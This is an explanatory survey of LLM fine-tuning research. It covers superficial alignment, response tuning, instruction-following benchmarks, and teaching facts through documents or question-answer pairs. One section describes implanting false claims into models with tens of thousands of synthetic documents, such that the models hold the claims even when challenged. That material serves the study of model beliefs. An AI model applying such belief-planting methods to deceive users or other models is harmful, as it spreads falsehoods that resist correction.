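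Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants, and rated them as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The workers also tended to prefer LIMA to a copy of the same base model trained on 52,000 request-answer pairs. This second result is more lasting, because the assistants in the comparison are long out of date.

Experiments with a smaller LLaMA suggested that the quality and variety of the data mattered more than the amount. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale, and varied questions worked better than wikiHow's uniform "how to" questions. Using up to 16 times as much data of the same kind made no difference. But adding a few examples of a kind the data lacked helped a great deal. The 1,000 pairs contained no conversations, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns in test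 conversations. After 30 dialogues were added, it failed in 1 of 46.

To explain this, Zhou and colleagues proposed the **superficial alignment hypothesis**. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which of its learned formats to use when interacting with people. The web is full of recipes, explanations and advice, so a base model can already predict such texts well. If the hypothesis is right, a thousand examples can suffice because they only need to teach the model which kind of text belongs after the assistant marker.

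### Training without the instructions

If a base model already connects requests with suitable replies, it should not need training data that pairs them. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by deleting the instructions from LIMA's pairs, including the 30 dialogues, and training on the replies alone, which they call response tuning. They kept the chat markers but left the user's turn empty. Apart from the markers, this amounts to domain adaptation with assistant replies as the domain.

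A judge model compared the outputs of response-tuned models with those of the same base models tuned on full instruction-response pairs. A 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of its comparisons, and the untuned base model won 2.4%. For OLMo, which was pretrained without deliberate instruction data, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

Hewitt and colleagues checked two ways in which the training data might still have connected requests to answers. The markers contained the words "user" and "assistant", which could have prompted an answer, but the win rate was still 41.8% when the letters A and B replaced them. Some replies also begin by restating the request. When GPT-4 rewrote the 99 replies that did so, OLMo's win rate was 43.3%, almost the same as before. Models trained with the instructions were still consistently better, but a model can learn to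 answer requests without them.

That leaves the question of why a base model doesn't answer in the first place. Hewitt and colleagues suspected that it already prefers the right reply to a wrong one, but prefers some other kind of text to both. To test the first half of this, they took random pairs from a large instruction dataset and checked how often a model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than the response to a different instruction:

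$$p_\theta(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction}) > p_\theta(\text{response}' \mid \text{instruction})$$

Instruction tuning did not improve the models' matching on this test. Llama-2-7B passed for 80.4% of pairs before any tuning and 77.4% after, and OLMo passed for 74.5% before and 74.3% after.

A model can pass the test and still fail to answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model gives a particular recipe a probability of $10^{-80}$, an explanation of kickball $10^{-100}$, and a list of further recipe requests $10^{-30}$. The model passes the test because it ranks the recipe above the kickball explanation, but it will write the list. Training on replies of all kinds multiplies the first two probabilities by the same enormous factor, which lifts both above the list and keeps the recipe ahead of the kickball explanation.

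The test is easy, though. A response chosen at random from the others is usually about a different subject, so a model can pass by matching topics. The result doesn't show that a base model can tell a good tiramisu recipe from a bad one.

### Three rules in place of training

If tuning mainly has to make replies in general more likely, a very crude change to the probabilities might do the job. Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules by hand and applied them to the untrained Llama-2-7B as it wrote. For each candidate token $w$ after the text so far $x$, the rules add up to a score $r(w, x)$, which adjusts the base model's probability:

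$$p(w \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, e^{r(w, x)}$$

One rule raises the end marker's score steadily as the response grows. After 100 tokens, it multiplies the marker's probability by about 400, before rescaling. Another rule subtracts 1.5 from the score of any token already in the response, which cuts the token's probability to less than a quarter of what it was. The last rule changes the scores of 15 fixed tokens. It makes "I" about 150 times less likely, because the base model often used the word to begin a mistaken refusal, and it makes line breaks, list markers and exclamation marks nearly three times as likely.

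With these rules, the base model won 24.4% of comparisons against the instruction-tuned one. Its win rate fell to 10.4% without the rule about the end marker, 14.3% without the rule about repetition, and 16.3% without the fixed tokens.

The rules don't cover how to answer any particular request, so that ability must come from the base model. But 24.4% is well short of what response tuning achieved, and some of the answers were poor. Hewitt and colleagues print three and consider only one, an explanation of kickball, really good, though they add that many others were more reasonable.

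### Narrow training, general answers

Response tuning still used good replies to all kinds of requests. Hewitt and colleagues next used pairs from a single narrow task, so that the replies would be the wrong kind for almost any other request. The table gives win rates against the instruction-tuned version of each model.

| Training data | Pairs | Llama-2-7B | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
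| Requests for Python code | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Titles and poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Names of dishes and recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Players' ratings and chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

In Hewitt and colleagues' experience, models that give reasonable responses score above 10%. By that standard, every dataset except chess produced a general assistant, though a weak one. The chess-trained models answered almost everything with a chess game, including a question about how US states got their names. The researchers speculate that this is partly because chess games begin with so few different moves.

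The other models kept to their training style only for requests close to the training data. A model trained on poems wrote a poem when given a title, but answered ordinary questions normally. To measure this for the model trained on maths problems, the researchers compared each request with the problems and each reply with their solutions. When a request closely resembled the problems, the model replied in the style and notation of the solutions. It answered most other requests normally, except that many replies unrelated to maths ended with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in the dataset do.

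Training on a narrow set of pairs therefore changes the model's style mostly on similar requests, but it makes the model answer nearly all requests. A developer who trains a base model only to write poems also gets a model that will give advice on medicines or explosives, a behavior the developer didn't ask for and probably didn't test. Hewitt and colleagues recommend testing any such model as if it were a general chatbot. Training on a narrow set of harmful pairs can also make a model's behavior broadly harmful.

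### What a few examples leave out

Most of this evidence consists of people's or models' preferences between two answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that such preferences can be badly misleading. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's pairs and another on 1,000 school maths problems with worked solutions. On new problems of the same kind, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. But a judge model, given the comparison prompt from the LIMA study, preferred the LIMA copy's response 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24% of the time, evidently because it favoured a chatbot's manner over a correct answer.

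They also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 training examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) similarly suggests that reasoning is less superficial than style.

Whether this refutes the hypothesis depends on what the extra examples did. They may have taught the model to reason better, or they may have made it more reliable at reasoning it could already do. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both explanations, which are hard to tell apart using a benchmark score.

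Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to make the question measurable. They define the complexity of a task $T$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program $P$ that uses the model and reaches a score of at least $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\,\}$$

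The program can contain a prompt, a set of training examples or some added weights, so the definition can be used to compare all these ways of adapting a model on one scale. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers searched for short programs and reported the best they found.

None of the three base models scored above 29.6% on school maths problems unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, brought the largest of them, OLMo 3 32B, to 72.2%. IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions that can be checked automatically, such as word counts and required keywords. OLMo 3 7B needed about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes, to reach its best IFEval score, five times what it needed for its best maths score. Once the developers had finished training the model as an assistant, anything beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. That training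 included material for both tests, which may explain part of the effect.

These results support a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which a good base model needs little extra information for many tasks. Some tasks may still need more than a thousand examples, and following exact instructions seems to be one of them. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that small, carefully selected training sets improved knowledge and answer quality but not IFEval scores, which were consistently higher with the full dataset.

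Measurements inside models support this. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their finished versions using probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states. In one test, the models had to say whether statements were true, including some that contained "not". The probes could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly, while the finished versions answered well. The base models already had the information, and training connected it to the answer.

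Training can also damage that connection. The finished models were on average worse than the base models at telling whether a person or an AI had written a German text, although the probes still separated the texts well. In the two models with saved checkpoints from each stage, the damage occurred during instruction tuning and resulted from changes in the early layers of the network, so it affected more than the last steps of processing.

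Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data. The added training improved the model's answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages, where its evidence for "AI" was stronger for human-written messages than for AI-written ones.

### Learning the instruction or the output format

A model can answer requests without making much use of the instruction's wording. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a model with 770 million parameters on several hundred academic tasks, each with a written definition and two solved examples. They then repeated the training, reducing the definitions to a list of permitted labels for classification tasks and removing them entirely for writing tasks. The scores on new tasks were almost the same.

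Before training, only 27% of the model's answers to classification tasks were permitted labels. Training on one instance of each task raised this to 97% and raised accuracy from 12.8% to 43%. Picking a permitted label at random gives 42.6% accuracy, so at that stage the model had learned the output format and hardly anything else. With 200 instances of each task, its accuracy reached 52%, slightly better than guessing.

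The model was small and the tasks were artificial, so the result may not apply to a modern assistant. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on 52,000 varied instructions. Removing the definitions at test time lowered its score on writing tasks from 44.4 to 34.8 and its accuracy on classification from 45.1% to 41.7%. So Alpaca was using the wording of the definitions, at least on writing tasks. This is probably because a model can't do well on so many different requests by learning one format per task, although the experiment didn't isolate this cause.

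### Control by description

Because an instruction-tuned model uses the wording of a request, the user can describe the result they want instead of writing the beginning of a suitable document, as they would for a domain-adapted base model. A doctor might write, "In two sentences, explain to the patient's family why we started antibiotics so quickly, and don't name any drugs." This request sets the length and audience and excludes drug names, for that reply only and without further training.

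How reliably models follow such descriptions depends heavily on the number of constraints. They do very well with one or two familiar ones. Leading models now score close to the maximum on IFEval, partly because developers train on its 25 types of constraint. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced 58 new types, such as writing two statements for every question. Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on the new set. The researchers attribute such gaps to overfitting, though some of the new constraints are also clearly harder.

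*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts up to three of these constraints into conversations of four to ten user turns. It includes a task only if a strong model met every constraint in at least one of eight attempts. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met all the constraints in 48.4% of tasks, and the average was 25.1%. Most models succeeded about a third as often with three constraints as with one.

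Models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones, and longer conversations made no detectable difference, so forgetting was not the problem. In *MultiChallenge Update*, Gupta and Siegel (2026) also report real progress in keeping to earlier instructions. On their conversation benchmark, models have more trouble revising a text over several versions.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, explains why constraints are much harder to meet together than separately. In one prompt, she asks for a short essay on renewable energy in three paragraphs, without the letter "e", with no word longer than eight letters, and including the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Across 15 models and up to 12 constraints, failures on different constraints were nearly independent, so the chance of meeting them all is roughly the product of the chances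 of meeting each one. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time will meet seven together only about 48% of the time ($0.9^7 \approx 0.48$).

The best model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Having the model plan its answer first did not help. Letting it correct itself or try five times delayed the drop by only one or two constraints.

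Constraints are also harder to meet when they apply to a whole document than when they apply to one section. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked models to write documents from an outline. GPT-5.5 met nearly all the single-section constraints, with an average score of 0.96. It scored 0.71 on whole-document constraints, although there were far fewer of them, and no model scored above 0.85. These scores give credit for each constraint met, so they are more lenient than the all-or-nothing percentages above. Constraints nested inside other constraints are harder still. At a nesting depth of three, *IFHierBench* (2026) reports full success rates of 35.3% for GPT-5.5, 22.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 6% or less for every other model tested. The paper suggests that instruction-tuning data contains few nested requests.

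Ordinary requests in a hospital are probably easier to follow than instructions such as writing an essay without the letter "e", but they are harder to score. For example, scoring a reply to a worried family requires judgement about whether it suits them. Xu and colleagues found that changing the judge model moved scores on such instructions by 5 to 9 points but hardly changed the ranking of the models.

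Developers can train a model directly to meet exact constraints, using reinforcement learning that rewards it whenever a program confirms that it met one. Pyatkin and colleagues used this method to raise an earlier checkpoint of Tülu 3 from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on their new constraints. But its score on a test of general requests, where a judge model picks the better answer, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, models trained this way tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe. Goldstein and colleagues found that this problem was much smaller when most of the reward depended on the content the user had asked for.

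## Teaching facts with documents or with questions and answers

The usual division of labour is to train a model on documents to teach it new facts, and on question-answer pairs to teach it how to reply. Cheng and colleagues' knowledge probes, on which training on raw text gained about half a point, cast some doubt on this approach. Experiments that teach the same facts in different formats cast more doubt on it. But documents can teach facts very well under some conditions, and those conditions explain most of the apparent conflict.

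### Ten tones and 259 articles

*From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) begins with two experiments that seem to confirm the common belief that fine-tuning teaches style well and facts poorly.

For the first, they collected 1,500 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot, and used a language model to rewrite the chatbot's replies in ten tones, including formal, sarcastic, melancholic and sycophantic. For each tone, they trained a separate copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, on 500 to 700 exchanges. The ten models then answered the same new prompts, and another model tried to match the ten replies to the ten tones. It matched 96.3% of the replies correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing, and got all ten right 94.7% of the time.

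For the second, they trained the same model on the full text of 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024. Its original training data ended in November 2023, before the events in the articles. After training had covered the text 40 times, they asked the model exam questions, such as what heat index a town in the Philippines had recorded on 28 April 2024. It answered 11% correctly.

The results contrast sharply, but the two experiments differ in at least four ways. First, Zhao and colleagues estimate that a tone amounts to about five bits of information, while the articles contained hundreds of separate facts. Second, many of those facts were numbers. Third, the tone models trained on chats and the fact models on articles. Fourth, the tone test looked just like the tone training, while the exam questions looked nothing like encyclopedia articles.

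### The same facts in five formats

To separate these causes, Zhao and colleagues invented facts and taught them to models in five formats. The facts were about obscure real people, companies and species, fictional ones, or a persona for the model to adopt, such as a park ranger called Leif. Some were numerical (a diplomat met 107 members of the Australian parliament), some categorical (a fossil occurs alongside a certain trilobite) and some emotional (a baker feels satisfaction when her dough rises). They taught each model 20, 200 or 4,000 facts, using about 200,000 characters of text in each format for every set of 20.

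| Training format | One example | Examples in 200,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | a direct question about a fact, with a short reply | 777 |
| Role play | a question to the person or thing itself, answered in character | 677 |
| Multi-turn | a question and answer inside a longer conversation | 430 |
| Reasoning | a problem whose solution uses the fact as a step | 340 |
| Article | encyclopedia-style prose containing many facts | 100 |

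They trained nearly 700 models and gave each one six tests. Three were direct questions about the fact, in plain, conversational or role-play form. Two were articles in which the model had to fill a gap or finish a sentence. The last was a reasoning problem that required the fact but didn't mention it. They kept only questions that a model could answer when the facts were in its prompt.

Models generally did best on tests that resembled their training, but articles were an exception. Models trained on question-answer pairs were better at filling gaps in articles and finishing them than models trained on articles. The models trained on articles did relatively badly on every test and worst on direct questions.

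Question-answer pairs came close to the best format on every test except reasoning problems. On those problems, training on worked reasoning helped more, though scores stayed fairly low. This fits what Tsunokake and colleagues saw at Hitachi, where a model could recall facts from the manuals but often failed to combine them.

Numbers were harder to learn than categories, especially from articles. The models usually got the order of magnitude right but the exact number wrong, for instance answering 912 instead of 578 for the number of donors to a campaign. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts rose, even though the amount of training text rose in proportion.

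Whether a fact described the model's own persona or something in the world made little difference. Zhao and colleagues conclude that teaching a task or style is not fundamentally different from teaching knowledge. They illustrate this with a series of small steps. A model that writes in British English is writing as if it were British. That is close to acting as an athlete who plays for England, which is close to acting as if England had won the World Cup. A model that consistently acts as if England had won has learned a (false) fact.

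The argument works against a sharp boundary between manner and facts, but teaching manner usually requires much less new information. Gemini could already write sarcastically before the tone experiment, so training only had to select one of the styles it had. But its earlier training could not supply a temperature measured in 2024. Manner will therefore often be easier to teach than facts.

It is also doubtful whether the grid tested the kind of documents used in domain adaptation. In the paper's example of article training, a user asks to hear about a shrub in its natural habitat, and the "article" is the assistant's reply, which has more than a dozen figures in two paragraphs. The appendix describes the articles as rewritten in several forms, but does not state whether any of them was plain text outside a chat, or which tokens counted toward the loss. The grid most likely compares long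 replies that contain many facts with short ones that contain a single fact.

Zhao and colleagues also tested only two models, both from the Gemini 1.5 family, and used LoRA for all the training. They set out to study datasets of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, which they consider typical of fine-tuning by customers, and they expect different trends in continued pretraining. Their runs with 4,000 facts used far more text but only one random seed.

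### Stored but out of reach

A model can reproduce a document almost perfectly and still fail to answer questions about it. One reason is the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found and named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as one naming Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". When a prompt then gave the description and left the name open, the model was no more likely to write the right name than random words.

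The loss explains how this can happen. If the name always comes first, training raises

$$p_\theta(\text{description} \mid \text{name})$$

and no term in the loss contains $p_\theta(\text{name} \mid \text{description})$. The two are related by Bayes' rule, so somebody who knew the first for every name could work out the second. But the network computes each probability directly from its weights, and nothing in the training forces the two to agree. A model trained on the sepsis guideline might therefore complete "Adults with suspected sepsis should receive" correctly and still fail when a nurse asks which patients need antibiotics within an hour.

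Changing the direction of training can improve a model's performance on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a family of models that learns partly by filling in blanks, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and with its words in reverse order, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than models given the same amount of ordinary training.

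The reversal curse, though, cannot explain all of the failures. A question that names a place and date and asks for the temperature presents the facts in the same order as most sentences reporting it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a second cause by controlling all of their models' training data. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work, and wrote a six-sentence biography of each. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

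When each person had only one biography, the models memorised the text, predicting the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy, but they answered questions about the other half of the people correctly 9.7% of the time. A larger model did no better, even after 1,350 passes over the biographies, but restating the same facts helped.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about people not in the questions |
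|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, facts in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

None of these changes gave the model new information about anyone. To find out what had changed, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers on the model's internal states as it read a biography. In models trained on one biography per person, a classifier could rarely identify the person's employer until just before the employer's name, when its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had evidently associated the employer with the whole preceding passage, as in "born on this date, in this town, educated at this university, so employed at Meta". A question contains only the person's name, so it lacks most of these cues. Accordingly, birth dates, which came straight after the name, were much easier to recover than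 the other facts, with an accuracy of 33%.

In models trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifier could identify all six facts almost perfectly before any of them had appeared. The order and wording kept changing, so the person's name was the only reliable cue, and the model had attached the facts to the name. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied only some people's biographies, answers about the other people also improved.

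Allen-Zhu and Li also got most of the benefit by mixing the questions with the biographies from the start, instead of saving them for fine-tuning. The questions again covered only half of the people, and accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% with one biography per person. But four fifths of the training examples were questions and answers, a much higher share than a normal training set would contain.

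These results largely explain the 11% in the Wikipedia experiment, where each article appeared 40 times in the same version. They explain the grid less well, because Zhao and colleagues had rewritten the articles there in several forms. Something else must have made those articles less effective, perhaps the number of facts in each one.

### Questions before documents

Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models only on biographies and questions. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, ran a similar experiment on Llama-2, which had already been trained on a large part of the web. They trained it on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about 256 films from 2023, as plain text with every token in the loss, and then tested it with questions about those films. They could also train on other film articles with questions and answers,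 but they trained no version of the model on questions about the 256 test films. The table gives exact matches for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% |
| Test articles | 27.6% |
| All articles, then questions on the other films | 30.3% |
| All articles and questions on the other films, mixed together | 39.4% |
| Articles and questions on the other films, then test articles | 45.4% |
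| Questions on the other films, then those questions with their articles, then test articles | 48.1% |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2% |

The third row shows the standard recipe, training on documents and then instruction tuning, which scored less than three points higher than training on documents alone. By then, the model's perplexity on the articles had fallen to about 1, the lowest possible value, so it could predict them almost word for word. Jiang and colleagues call this gap between predicting a text and answering questions about it the "perplexity curse".

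Moving the questions ahead of the new articles made the biggest difference. One proposed explanation is that a model that has learned how people ask for facts then stores facts from documents in a way that makes them easier to retrieve. Several checks support this. Showing the test articles again during instruction tuning did not help (30.2%), so forgetting was not the reason the standard recipe failed. When each question came before its own article in the training order, the score was 38.2%, against 27.2% when it came after. But the gap was only 45.9% to 43.2% in a different arrangement that cycled through all the data three times.

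The skill also carried over to other subjects. Training on questions and articles about other subjects raised the score on films to 36.9%, compared with 23.6% for the standard recipe on the same data. A model trained this way on Wikipedia correctly answered 58.1% of questions about Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people after training on their biographies, compared with 29.6% for a model without the preparation. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 showed a similar gain on films, from 46.4% with the standard recipe to 62.7%.

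In this experiment the facts came from documents, as the usual view says they should, but how many of them the model could use depended on earlier training with question-and-answer pairs about something else. A developer who starts from an instruction-tuned model may already have part of this benefit, although Jiang and colleagues' pairs were much closer to their test than general instruction data would be.

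In the plain-document runs, the models had trouble keeping to the question-answer format after several passes over the raw text, so Jiang and colleagues added 64 question-answer pairs to the documents to preserve it. Heavy training on the articles also made the models lose some facts they had learned earlier.

### Making a small corpus large

A language model can write five differently worded versions of a company's only manual. EntiGraph, a method from 2024, goes further than rewording. It first extracts entities from the source documents, such as people, places and concepts, and then prompts a language model to write about how they relate to one another. A fact that appears once in the source will then appear in many passages, from different angles. The developers then train a model on these passages as plain text.

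In the main experiment of *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), GPT-4 expanded 1.3 million tokens of source text into 455 million. Training on the expanded corpus improved accuracy 80% as much as giving the model the source documents when it answers. Repeatedly rephrasing the source worked much less well, and additional text soon added little. Rewording and reordering were enough in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, but their biographies held six unconnected facts, while a real text has arguments and relations that a paraphrase leaves in the same place.

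Since GPT-4 wrote the new text, some of the gain might come from knowledge already in GPT-4 rather than from the sources. The comparison with having access to the documents doesn't rule this out.

Later work keeps the basic plan. *SPA* (2026) expands a small corpus with a set of engineered prompts and continues pretraining on the output. It uses only the documents, not the test questions, so the same expanded corpus can serve many uses.

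### One fact in forty thousand documents

A correct answer to a question is fairly weak evidence that a model has learned a fact. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model would also use an implanted fact when nobody mentions it, and stick to it when challenged. They call this depth of belief and measure it by the model's behavior and internal states. They chose 24 false claims so that a correct guess or earlier knowledge could not be mistaken for learning. For each claim, they wrote a detailed account of a world where it was true and had a language model generate 40,000 synthetic documents set in that world. They then trained an instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters on each claim's documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

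One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The trained model used the higher temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and accounted for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. The researchers also told models that their recent training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense. In another test, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. The models kept to most of the implanted claims in both tests. When the researchers instead put the claim in the prompt, in the most convincing form they could find, the model used it at first but often gave it up when challenged.

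How well this worked depended on how plausible the claim was. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but it identified the law as false when asked to find errors in a text stating it. Probes trained to separate true from false statements also distinguished most implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They failed only on invented news, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended.

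Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents. With the total fixed at 40,000, using more kinds of document hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in indirect reasoning. Paraphrases of a single text worked worst for indirect reasoning. Attributing the claim to famous institutions, to invented ones or to nobody made no real difference. Documents also worked better than the same amount of purely informational text with no fictional setting, such as a newspaper or textbook.

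They then compared documents with chats about the same claims. Chats taught the claims less well than documents when the loss covered only the assistant's replies, as is standard, but equally well when it also covered the user's messages. Masking the user's messages therefore affected how well the model learned facts, although it had made little difference to the quality of replies in the experiments described earlier. The extra scored tokens may fully explain this effect, since the user's messages also dealt with the subject of the claim.

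The results also conflict with those from the grid, where question-answer pairs clearly beat articles. Slocum and colleagues found that documents worked at least as well as chats, but their chats contained long replies, and their models were trained on vastly more text about each claim.

### What models do with beliefs from documents

Training a new model for every claim is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to replace these runs with a single one. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about many false facts. They put a tagged statement of the fact before each document and excluded that statement from the loss. After training, they put facts the model had never seen in the tag and asked about them. They counted an answer only if it relied on the fact without mentioning that the fact came from the prompt.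 On simple questions, the share of answers that counted rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

Here the model learned how to treat statements in a tag, which is a matter of conduct rather than knowledge, and it learned this mostly from documents. Sutradhar and Roger's main training mixture also included about 6% chat examples. In a smaller run that used only documents and covered 40 facts, the rate rose from 0.08 to 0.32. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, so statements from elsewhere may work less well.

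When a user twice insisted that reliable sources contradicted the answer, the model that had encountered the fact only in the tag also kept its answer less often than models trained on 10,000 documents about that one fact.

A model can learn a fact without changing much else. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's answers to closely related questions, but not its answers to loosely related ones or its behavior on other tasks. In the same work, training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views did affect a separate task measuring gender bias. The two kinds of training differed in subject as well as format, so the format may not explain the different results. Unlike the baking temperature in the cake experiment, which determines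 what the oven code should contain, a fact about factory farming doesn't require any particular action.

This makes the word "belief" a little misleading. The blog post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. The gravity example supports this, because in the same model one test found the false law and another found the true one.

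### When new facts encourage invention

Teaching facts through question-and-answer pairs carries a risk even if the model learns them. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning on new knowledge may make a model more likely to hallucinate, or state invented things as fact.

The training loss may explain this. Suppose a training pair gives "578" as the number of donors to a campaign, and the model has no way of knowing this. Training can only lower the loss by making the model give a definite number anyway. If the model has not yet memorised that number, or if the next question is about a different campaign, it will tend to answer with some plausible figure. The figure of 912 donors in Zhao and colleagues' grid looks like an example. Pairs whose answers the model already knows would not teach this tendency, nor would pairs whose answer is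 an admission of ignorance.

Training on documents has the same problem. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things were real or fictional, including real places, famous fictional ones such as Hogwarts, and names the researchers had made up. Models trained on thousands of documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones. The model trained on documents about many facts, with each fact stated in the tag, kept most of that ability. Scores on three standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning did not change noticeably in either case, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage.

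False documents are an extreme case, and true ones may do less harm. But the model has no independent way to tell an accurate document about an unfamiliar product from a false one, so both pose much the same difficulty.

### How much text each fact gets

The studies disagree less once we account for the amount of text per fact. In Zhao and colleagues' grid, each fact had about 10,000 characters of training text (roughly 2,500 tokens), which the model saw 100 times. Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens for each claim and its background. In their experiments, the model usually began to adopt a claim between 1 and 5 million tokens, at least 400 times the amount in the grid. Their claims were probably harder to teach, because most of them contradicted something the model already knew. Even so, Zhao and colleagues tested amounts of text at which documents had hardly started to work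 in the other study.

With so little text, pairs have a clear advantage because each one puts the name, the question and the answer together in the form the user will later use, while most of a document's tokens are about other things. As the amount of text grows, this matters less, and the variety of documents begins to help in uses that no pair anticipated. A hospital that only wants correct answers about its one-hour rule could probably manage with a few dozen well-written pairs. If it also wants the rule to affect staffing plans and drug orders, the cake experiment suggests that varied documents would work better.

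For the more plausible claims, Slocum and colleagues could use substantially fewer unique documents and repeat them more often without weakening the effect. But for one of the least plausible claims, the rate of belief fell from 80% to 50% when they trained the model repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of once on 40,000.

The same reasoning applies even to corpora of billions of tokens. Pretraining teaches models an enormous number of facts from plain text, but the best-known facts appear in thousands of places, in different words and orders, and often in answers to questions. The web therefore already supplies the variation that Allen-Zhu and Li had to add by hand. Most facts lack this variation. Golovneva and colleagues argue that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens because a few things are mentioned very often and most things rarely, so many facts appear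 in only one direction. The legal corpus that barely improved a Taiwanese model's exam results may have had a similar weakness, because even a very large collection of law can state a particular rule only a few times, in the fixed wording of the statute.

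## Controlling style, voice and variety

In the experiment with ten tones, a few hundred chats were enough to make a model reliably sarcastic or formal. But people in the same field write in different styles, and the two methods differ in how much of that variation they keep.

Training on raw text teaches the model the full range of the corpus, including its long and short sentences, its layout and its mistakes. If hospital letters misspell "receive" 2% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model misspells it at the same rate. Instruction tuning on request-reply pairs also trains the model to match its data, but only the replies. Most instruction data has one reply per request, often from a small team or a few other models, so the model has a much narrower range to match.

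### Five openings

Suppose a doctor asks a model for a note explaining to a family why their mother got antibiotics so quickly. The table gives invented probabilities for five ways the note might open, before and after tuning it on replies that nearly all begin with sympathy.

| Opening | Base model | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| "We started antibiotics..." | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| "Your mother has..." | 0.25 | 0.02 |
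| "Sepsis is..." | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| "When she arrived..." | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| "I understand how worrying..." | 0.10 | 0.92 |

The chance that two notes open in the same way is the sum of the squared probabilities:

$$C = \sum_i p_i^2$$

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) calls this the collision probability. Its inverse, $1/C$, is the effective number of choices, since $K$ equally likely openings give a value of $K$. In the example, $C$ rises from 0.225 to 0.848, so the effective number of openings falls from 4.4 to 1.2.

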